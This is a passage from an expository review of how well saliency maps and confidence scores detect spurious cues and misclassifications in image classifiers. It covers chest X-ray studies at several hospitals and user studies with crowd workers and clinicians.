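| | Activations on the 2 by 2 grid | Mean | Score | Map after rescaling |
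|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First scanner** | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| **Second scanner** | 3, 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

If a network responds uniformly to a change in contrast across the whole image, the patient's diagnosis can reverse while the map stays the same. Real networks will rarely respond this uniformly, so the map may change somewhat. But even a perfect map would have no particular region to highlight, because the change is everywhere.

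The view in the pneumonia task poses a similar problem, because it changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders and abdomen. A network could therefore recognise the view from the lungs alone, and its maps would overlap well with the expert boxes even though it relied on the wrong evidence. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods can't remove a spurious cue inside the mask.

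Background blur is a less clear case. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a cue with a location because they blurred only the background, so they could say where an ideal map should be bright. But people don't easily notice blur, and even a perfect map would show only that the network used the background. An analyst might blame the objects there and never consider how sharp they were.

A wrong training label does not correspond to any region of the image, which may be why the maps of mislabelled images in the 2020 experiments looked so similar to those of correctly labelled ones.

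### Checking a cue that someone already suspects

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can still help to confirm that a network relies on a visible cue that the user already suspects. They recommend choosing images that contain the cue and drawing the map for the class the cue appeared with in training. When the cue has caused a misclassification, this will usually be the predicted class.

They also tested whether people benefit from knowing about the cue in advance. They asked 200 participants to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale as in the earlier study, and told only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. This time, a control group saw predictions with no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

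| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad map** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept test (TCAV)** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **None** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the possible cues and had the TCAV results rejected the spurious network. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can measure dependence on the tag directly. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the spurious network by one point compared with no explanation, but telling people about the cues didn't lower it further. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without convincing them that the network was faulty.

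Changing the image is often an easier way to test a suspected cue than reading a map. To test a tag, an analyst can paste it onto images from other classes and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their own networks. This avoids false alarms from maps that highlight a tag the network ignores. The analyst can also test contrast, which a map might not show, by adjusting it and running the network again.

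On a pooling network, the values in a raw class activation map add up to the class score minus its bias. Subtracting the raw map for the image without the tag from the raw map for the image with it therefore shows where all the extra evidence appeared, including any outside the tag.

Maps have a clearer advantage when nobody has yet suggested a cue to test, since a bright patch over a tag may lead someone to test the tag. The cue has to be visible, occupy its own part of the image and appear in the examples the analyst inspects, unless software that clusters large numbers of maps finds it first.

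## Whether map measurements can detect wrong predictions

An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on a misleading cue can test this on chosen images, but error detection requires a warning about each new prediction, without its true label. Software could compute such a warning from the map, for example by measuring how much of the highlighted area on an X-ray falls inside the chest. But the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class already provides a warning, because it tends to be lower when the prediction is wrong. A map measurement is therefore useful only if it detects errors better than this probability does, or improves detection when combined with it.

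### Ranking predictions by trustworthiness

A detector gives each prediction a score that should be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The error-detection AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher, which is useful only to someone who knows the direction is reversed.

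Suppose a network makes five predictions. A clinic accepts them in order from most to least confident, stops at some point, and sends the rest to a doctor. The last two columns show the result of stopping at each row.

| Confidence | Outcome | Share accepted | Share of accepted predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
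| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Pairing each of the three correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The last two columns give the points on the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. The average of the last column, about 0.20, is the area under that curve (AURC), and lower is better.

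Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that a more accurate network tends to have a lower risk-coverage curve even if its score ranks errors no better. AUROC is therefore safer for comparing scores across networks. However, it ignores how rare errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

### The confidence baseline

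In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest score, the softmax probability of the predicted class. They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs from 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

| Dataset | Error rate | Error-detection AUROC | Mean probability of wrong predictions |
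|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The probabilities in the last column can't be taken at face value. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average probability of 86%, and the digit classifier assigned 91% to random noise. The ranking still worked because correct answers usually had even higher probabilities.

The CIFAR-10 result also illustrates the problem of false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel calculated the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, which is roughly the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, averaged over possible thresholds. It was 43%, much better than the 5% for random flagging, but many flagged predictions would still be correct.

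Later methods have not reliably improved on this baseline in medical imaging. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six datasets, ranging from patches of colon tissue to photographs of the retina. Some of the methods averaged the predictions of several networks or ran one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Another compared each image's internal features with those of the training images. None consistently beat the softmax probability. The scores detected some errors, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most datasets they still missed a very high share of errors at a false alarm rate of 20%.

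A network can also become better calibrated, so that its probabilities match its accuracy more closely, without getting better at detecting its errors. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two networks that made identical predictions. The first reported its true chance of being right, while the second compressed the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82 because compressing the values didn't change their order.

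Bernhardt and colleagues studied images like those used in training. Steinmetz and others tested biomedical classifiers under realistic changes in the data in a large 2026 evaluation, which Chapagai and colleagues cite for the same conclusion that no score consistently beats simple baselines.

### A test at three hospital sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can improve on confidence when a classifier is used at a new hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per X-ray, this gave 303,768 decisions for each network.

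A network reports, or "flags", a finding when its probability p exceeds a threshold t that the researchers had tuned on NIH data. The measure of confidence is the distance from this threshold:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 gives a margin of about +1.4 and a probability of 0.1 gives about −0.8. The margin's sign determines the decision, and its absolute value is the confidence score. A second score compares the probabilities for the X-ray and its mirror image, on the assumption that a reliable answer shouldn't change much when the image is flipped.

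To turn a map into a number, Chapagai and colleagues measured its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total value, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map gets 1. The researchers obtained the region from a network that outlines the lungs and heart, then enlarged it slightly to include the lowest corners of the lungs. The measure needs no true label, so a hospital could compute it for every patient.

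The researchers set out three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that maps of the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. The second was that maps of false alarms would be less concentrated than maps of correct flags. The third was that adding enrichment to the confidence scores would improve error detection at a new hospital.

DenseNet's flags were wrong 64% of the time at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi, so there were many errors to detect. The thresholds also transferred poorly. DenseNet's sensitivity to edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients with edema above most of those without it.

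The first hypothesis held for DenseNet when the researchers looked at each finding separately. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. Enrichment might therefore help a hospital notice that its images differ from the training data, but a change in enrichment doesn't show which predictions are wrong, or even whether the network has become less reliable.

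### False alarms with plausible maps

The next table gives the error-detection AUROC of each score for flagged findings. Enrichment comes from Grad-CAM maps.

| Network and site | Margin | Mirror agreement | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet, NIH** | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 |
| **DenseNet, Stanford** | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 |
| **DenseNet, Hanoi** | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 |
| **Transformer, NIH** | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
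| **Transformer, Stanford** | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 |
| **Transformer, Hanoi** | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

Enrichment was nearly uninformative except for DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin detected errors better. The margin was a modest detector, with values well below those Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for small photographs.

The result makes sense for DenseNet because its raw map adds up to the class score minus its bias, so a confident false alarm requires strong evidence for the finding. Chapagai and colleagues found that this evidence usually lay in the chest, as it did for correct flags. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1. Viviano and colleagues had also found no obvious difference between right and wrong predictions in their averaged X-ray maps.

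The third hypothesis is a fairer test of the maps, because a weak score can still help if it detects errors that confidence misses. The researchers used half of the NIH test patients to fit two versions of a logistic model, one with enrichment and one without. Each version combines weighted scores into one probability that a decision is correct. They then compared the two versions on the other half of the NIH test patients and at the new sites.

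| Network and site | Without enrichment | With enrichment | Change in AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet, NIH** | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| **DenseNet, Stanford** | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| **DenseNet, Hanoi** | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| **Transformer, NIH** | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| **Transformer, Stanford** | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
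| **Transformer, Hanoi** | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

The study found no benefit from this measurement, and because no interval extends above 0.011, its data rule out all but a tiny gain. In Hanoi, adding enrichment clearly made the DenseNet detector worse. The margin alone (0.685) did better than both combinations there, so the weight on mirror agreement had not transferred well either.

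A clinic in Hanoi that kept only the half of DenseNet's flags with the largest margins would have reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment would have raised the share slightly, from 64% to 65%.

### Why the relation reversed

In the NIH data, DenseNet flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjustment for the other two scores, so the fitted model gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In the Hanoi data, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct, so the weight had the wrong sign.

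Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the mix of findings. An enlarged heart produces a concentrated map, with a median enrichment of about 1.94 at both sites. Maps of infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, are more diffuse, with medians of 1.44 at the NIH and 1.33 in Hanoi. If the classifier's flags for enlarged hearts are right more often than its flags for infiltration at one hospital but not at another, enrichment will seem to predict correctness only at the first.

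Suppose, as an extreme example, that at both hospitals every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for infiltration has 1.4. Enrichment then can't distinguish wrong flags from correct ones within either finding.

| | Enlarged heart: right / wrong | Infiltration: right / wrong | AUROC of enrichment, both findings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 30 / 70 | 40 / 60 | 0.45 |
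| **Hospital B** | 80 / 20 | 30 / 70 | 0.75 |

A detector fitted at Hospital A would treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. At Hospital B, it would then mark the most reliable flags as likely errors, even though the maps are the same at both hospitals.

The published counts fit this explanation. DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays in Hanoi, but only 58 X-rays there were positive for it according to the reference labels, so at least 70% of the flags were wrong. At the NIH, infiltration was the most common of the 12 findings, with 4,263 flags and 3,893 positive X-rays, so the counts do not imply a similarly high error rate.

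The researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each finding that had at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags at a site. DenseNet's median was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, compared with 0.484 and 0.618 when they pooled the findings. Analyzing findings separately removes most of the reversal but also most of the signal. Enrichment reliably exceeded chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did in 14.

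Other differences may have contributed. Radiologists labelled the Hanoi X-rays by consensus, but some of the NIH false alarms were probably real findings missing from the labels, so their maps would look like those of correct flags. The beam passed from back to front in all the Hanoi X-rays, but from front to back in 38% of the NIH ones.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers computed enrichment on smaller samples with LIME and SHAP instead of Grad-CAM. LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the changes in output, while SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes relative to a set of background images. For DenseNet, the AUROC rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

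A hospital could avoid the wrong weight by refitting the detector on its own labelled cases. When Chapagai and colleagues tried this in Hanoi, enrichment got a positive weight of 0.348, but the gain for DenseNet's flags was only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. Refitting gave no reliable gain for flagged findings at any site with either network. This analysis was exploratory because the researchers added it after the planned tests.

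### Missed findings

When a network doesn't flag a finding, it may have missed it. For these negative decisions, DenseNet's enrichment had AUROCs of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. A concentrated map was therefore a warning sign, because maps tended to be more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives.

Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as the sign of a near miss. A real lesion often produces class evidence in the chest that falls just short of the threshold. In a healthy patient the positive evidence is weaker, and the few positive values may lie anywhere. The margin already detects near misses, since a score just below the threshold has a small margin. Its AUROCs were 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842 at the three sites. Adding enrichment to the detector fitted at the NIH therefore raised DenseNet's AUROC by at most 0.002.

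Local refitting raised the AUROC for DenseNet's missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi, and for the transformer's by 0.052 at Stanford. These are the study's only clear gains from enrichment, and they required labelled cases from each new hospital. DenseNet's weight on enrichment was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi, but only −0.01 at the NIH, so nobody could have learned the useful weights before deployment.

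The bad thresholds may explain part of the gain at Stanford. If the threshold for edema is much too high, a patient with edema can get a score far below it, which will look like a confident negative. Enrichment doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can partly correct the mistake. The reported sensitivities imply that DenseNet missed about 120 of the 121 cases of edema and 190 of the 220 enlarged hearts at Stanford. These misses make up about half of its 595 missed findings there, and adjusting the two thresholds would address them directly. Chapagai and colleagues similarly conclude that a hospital should use its labelled cases to retune thresholds and confidence scores.

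### How far the X-ray result reaches

The study tested one coarse way of summarising a map. The chest region contains both lungs and the heart, so a map over the healthy left lung counts as plausible even if the network has predicted a lesion on the right. Using such a large region made the measure fair to every finding, since between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked lay inside it. But enrichment can't detect when a map highlights the wrong part of the chest.

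Some of the study's results suggest that finer location matters. At Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet's map fell inside the area marked by radiologists for 54% of all annotated findings, but for 69% of those the network flagged, so the maps were better placed when the network detected a finding than when it missed one. A method for detecting wrong predictions can't use this measurement directly, because a radiologist must mark the finding first. It could use a rough expected area for each finding, such as the heart for an enlarged heart, though lesions can occur anywhere in the lungs.

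Chapagai and colleagues also suggest measuring disagreement between explanation methods, which might behave differently. For DenseNet, the enrichment values from Grad-CAM and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

The transformer's results are weaker evidence about heatmaps in general, because its Grad-CAM maps were almost uniform, with median enrichments between 0.98 and 1.21, and the researchers did not test methods designed for transformers. LIME and SHAP gave AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 for the transformer's flags at all three sites, so the lack of a signal was not limited to Grad-CAM. Both networks passed the weight-randomization test, so it is unlikely that the maps failed simply because they did not reflect what the networks had learned.

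Noisy labels limit the NIH results, but not those from the other two sites. The Stanford data had few cases of some findings, including only 10 lesions. The researchers did not test how radiologists would use the maps, and a radiologist might notice something that a single number does not capture.

They cite three other X-ray studies from 2026 that fit their result. Zain and others examined the maps of false positives in the Hanoi data and concluded that overlap between a map and an annotated box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when to defer to a human, but found only marginal gains within one dataset. Mamun and others found that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable on data from elsewhere, while the predicted probabilities became less well calibrated.

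### Using attributions without judging the picture

Enrichment tests whether a map looks sensible. Attribution-based confidence, which Jha and others proposed in 2019, uses the attributions to decide how to alter the image. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), software generates a random sample of similar images, weighted by how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. If 150 of 200 altered images still get the label "dog", one could assign the prediction a confidence of 0.75.

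This approach has an advantage over measuring a single map because running the network on altered images gives new information about its behavior. The map only helps to choose the alterations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that the method assumes the attributions accurately describe each part's contribution, and that its users would have to justify that assumption. A stable answer can also be wrong. A network that relies on a hospital tag may give the same wrong answer for every altered image that still shows the tag. To show that the attributions are worth computing, a test would have to compare the method with both the softmax probability and random alterations of the same size.

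*GAIA* (2023) computes attribution gradients for each class at every cell of the network's feature maps, measures how abnormal their patterns are and combines the results into one number. Unlike enrichment, this number doesn't depend on whether the highlighted region makes sense to a person.

In a pooling network, the gradients of a class score at the last feature maps are the same for every image, so any useful variation must come from gradients at earlier layers or gradients of the probabilities. A measurement based on these gradients can contain information that an ordinary class activation map does not.

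But *GAIA* aims to detect images unlike those in the training data, which is a different task from detecting errors. A photograph of a car is unfamiliar to a network trained on animals, and any answer the network gives will be wrong. Most mistakes between cats and dogs, though, happen on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs. Bernhardt and colleagues found that better detection of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve the detection of ordinary errors.

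### Signals beyond confidence on photographs

Two recent studies of photographs tested whether a network's internal features contain useful information that its confidence leaves out. Neither study used saliency maps.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) examined a ten-class network whose most common errors were 67 dogs labelled as cats and 66 cats labelled as dogs. It measured how far each image's features lay from those the network normally produces. This distance helped identify errors, but less than confidence did, and adding it to the confidence scores made error detection worse. This resembles the X-ray result, except that here the extra signal hurt without a move to a new hospital.

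*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Shin and Kim argue that the final layer ignores some differences between images, so two images can get the same softmax probability even if one has features that are very unusual for the predicted class. Their method, CANARY, measures how typical these ignored features are. In tests with five networks, its AUROC matched or exceeded that of the softmax probability in 379 of 385 comparisons. The gains were largest where the softmax probability worked poorly, especially on photographs that differed naturally from the training data.

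The final layer of a pooling network also does not use the location of evidence, so Shin and Kim's result is a reason not to dismiss map measurements altogether. They may be more useful on photographs than on chest X-rays, because a dog and the cushion beside it occupy separate places, while most of the evidence for a real or a false lesion lies within the chest. A test on photographs would need an equivalent of the chest region that doesn't require the true label, such as an outline of the main object from a separate network. It would also need to check the measurement within each class, because combining classes can give misleading results, as combining findings does for X-rays.

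## Whether people spot errors when shown a map

Several research groups have tested whether crowd workers, machine learning experts and hospital clinicians can spot wrong predictions by looking at the maps. The maps seldom helped people much, and sometimes made them more willing to accept wrong predictions.

### What the participants had to do

The most direct way to measure error detection is to show people an image and the network's prediction and ask them whether the prediction is right. In a harder version, people see maps for several classes and have to say which class is correct.

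In other studies, people know the prediction is wrong and guess which label the network gave. This is closer to diagnosing errors than to spotting them. In another task, people study examples of a network's behaviour and then predict what it will do with a new image. They don't see a map for the new image, so the task can't test whether a map helps people spot a wrong prediction.

Average accuracy can hide a map's effect on error detection. Suppose people accept 70% of a classifier's correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones, and a map makes them more trusting, so they accept 80% and 60% instead. If half the predictions are wrong, people make the right decision 60% of the time with or without the map, but with it they miss 60% of the errors instead of 50%.

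### Judging labels for everyday objects and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people recruited online to accept or reject the labels of a ResNet-34. About half of them judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label and its probability, along with a definition and three sample images of the predicted class. Each participant then worked with one of these aids, or with none:

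- **Grad-CAM**, computed for the predicted class.
- **Extremal perturbation**, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score.
- **Salient object map**, which a separate network draws around the most prominent object without using the classifier at all.
- **Nearest examples**, the three training images of the predicted class whose internal features are closest to those of the photograph.

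The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

| Aid | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| **Grad-CAM** | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| **Extremal perturbation** | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
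| **Salient object map** | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| **Nearest examples** | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

People who saw Grad-CAM maps accepted slightly more labels, both right and wrong, so their average accuracy hardly changed. It went from 73.2% to 73.9% on ImageNet and from 58.3% to 58.5% on dogs, differences small enough to be due to chance. On dogs, people who used extremal perturbation or nearest examples did significantly worse than those with no aid, in a comparison that also included images altered to fool the network.

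Maps would be most valuable for errors that the network makes with high confidence, because a confidence threshold doesn't catch them. Nguyen and colleagues included 50 such errors in each set, all with a probability of at least 0.8. On ImageNet, people rejected 43% of these wrong labels without an aid and 40% with Grad-CAM. On dogs, they rejected 26% without an aid and 20% with Grad-CAM. These results show no sign of a benefit, though each figure rests on only about 100 judgments.

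The findings were more favourable when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet results to match how often each kind of image occurs, since real predictions are mostly right. A simple rule that accepts every label with a probability of at least 0.55 would be correct 80.8% of the time. People without an aid were correct 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%.

For Grad-CAM, this gain came from people accepting more correct labels. On easy images that the network had classified correctly, by far the most common kind, acceptance rose from 92% to 98%. Rejection of wrong labels changed by −3 to +1 percentage points, depending on the network's confidence. A map can thus improve decisions on average by helping people accept correct predictions, without helping them detect errors. Even the higher acceptance may have had little to do with the network's reasoning, since people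 shown salient object maps also beat the threshold rule by about 6 points or more.

### Choosing between the maps of four classes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. They hid the class names so that workers had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge of the classes. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72% of correct predictions and 67% of incorrect ones for bird photographs. For ImageNet, they believed 71% of correct predictions and 55% of incorrect ones.

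Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has already been told. They may be right, but the study had no group without explanations, so the workers might have believed most predictions anyway, on the reasonable assumption that a classifier is usually right. The results do show that workers who saw the maps could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones on the bird photographs.

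The main task avoided some of this bias by showing four maps of the same image, each for a different class, and asking which class was correct. When the network was wrong, the four maps included the one for the true class. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM task | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
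| **Choose the correct class** | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| **Choose the class the network predicted** | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

For misclassified birds, workers identified the class the network had predicted about twice as often as chance, but identified the true class no better than chance. The maps therefore helped them tell what the network had predicted, but not whether it was right. This could also explain the high score on correctly classified birds, because a worker who always picks the class the network seems to have predicted will score higher when the network is right. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent, and both could be true.

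The workers still valued explanations. They said a classifier without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered the rating to 3.5 when they saw how they had done.

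### Guessing which wrong label the network gave

Even when people know that a prediction is wrong, maps may not help them understand it. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave crowd workers a misclassified ImageNet photograph and its true label. The workers had to guess which of five labels the network had chosen. The other four were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation.

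In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 81% of the time without the maps and 73% with them. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for two separate groups of workers, and accuracy again fell, from 73% without the maps to 63% with them.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. The table leaves out six photographs whose reference labels seemed to be wrong.

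| Apparent cause in the second experiment | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The two classes look alike** | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| **The network used only part of the object** | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| **The network named another object** | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| **The network relied on the surroundings** | 18 | 59% | 41% |

Look-alike classes account for nearly all of the overall fall. With random alternatives, a worker can often find the network's label by choosing the option that looks most like the object in the photograph. Five heatmaps don't help with that and may distract the worker. Four similar-looking alternatives would have made the task harder without maps, and the maps might then have been more likely to help.

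For errors based on the surroundings, the workers did significantly worse with the maps, though on only 18 photographs. This result is more surprising, because if a network predicts "shower curtain" from a photograph of a bathroom, a map over the bathroom should be a good clue. The slight gains for partial objects and other objects were not significant. Every worker in the map condition saw all five maps, so the study can't show what effect Grad-CAM would have had alone.

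### Predicting the network's answer to a new image

Maps helped more in an experiment on learning how a network behaves. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG16 would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images. The network had correctly recognised the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels.

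Participants who saw maps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph out of 14. The maps helped people notice particular features the network was sensitive to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps gave "very limited help" in anticipating its answers.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger set of experiments, with 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios. According to Kim and colleagues, participants first studied a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new images without explanations. Heatmap methods helped much more in some scenarios than in others, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

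Both studies gave people several explained examples to learn from. Maps work better this way than when people judge one prediction at a time, because a feature that recurs across several failures is easier to recognise than an odd patch on one image. But the smaller study found only a slight gain, and it used a different kind of heatmap from Grad-CAM.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

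The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and most had no special knowledge of the images. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) instead tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

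After two cases without help, the clinicians saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

They also made the fault easy to see. The biased model's heatmaps lay entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one X-ray with highlights over bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

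| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73.0% | – |
| **Standard model** | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| **Standard model with heatmap** | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| **Biased model with heatmap** | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate. The estimated benefit of showing them heatmaps was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial can't rule out that heatmaps undo more than half of the harm, but it gives no good reason to expect that. According to The Hospitalist, the biased predictions reduced accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients did not have.

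This trial is the strongest evidence that an obviously misplaced map may not be enough of a warning. The clinicians had medical knowledge and other information about the patient, but a bright patch over a collarbone doesn't show that the model is using age. To benefit from the map, a clinician has to know that the patch marks the model's evidence, recognise that the evidence is irrelevant, and then set aside a prediction that may otherwise look reasonable. The trial measured the final diagnosis, so it can't show which of these steps failed.

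### Maps of likely failure

Ordinary maps show where the evidence for an answer is in an image. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes a map designed to show the source of a likely mistake instead. The study used a visual question answering network, which answers questions about photographs, such as "What kind of truck is this?"

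People usually get an attention map with the answer, showing which parts of the image the network weighted most. Ray and colleagues compared these maps with records of where humans looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.32 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People tended to expect a right answer when the map covered the relevant part of the image, so the maps barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The false alarms in the X-ray study also had plausible maps.

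To make an error map, the researchers trained a second network to predict whether the first would answer wrongly, using the image, the question, the attention weights and the scores of the possible answers as inputs. They then applied Grad-CAM to the second network's output for "failure". If the first network is likely to confuse a dump truck with a pickup, the error map should highlight the truck. The error maps' correlation with human attention was 0.28 for wrong answers and 0.21 for right ones, a small but real difference.

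Crowd workers then judged whether the network would answer each question correctly. One group saw the error map with the attention map that best separated right from wrong answers on other data. Another saw it with an attention map trained to resemble human attention. The table gives the workers' accuracy.

| Shown with the image and question | Network right | Network wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
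| **Nothing more** | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
| **Ordinary attention map** | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| **Selected attention map and error map** | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| **Human-like attention map and error map** | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

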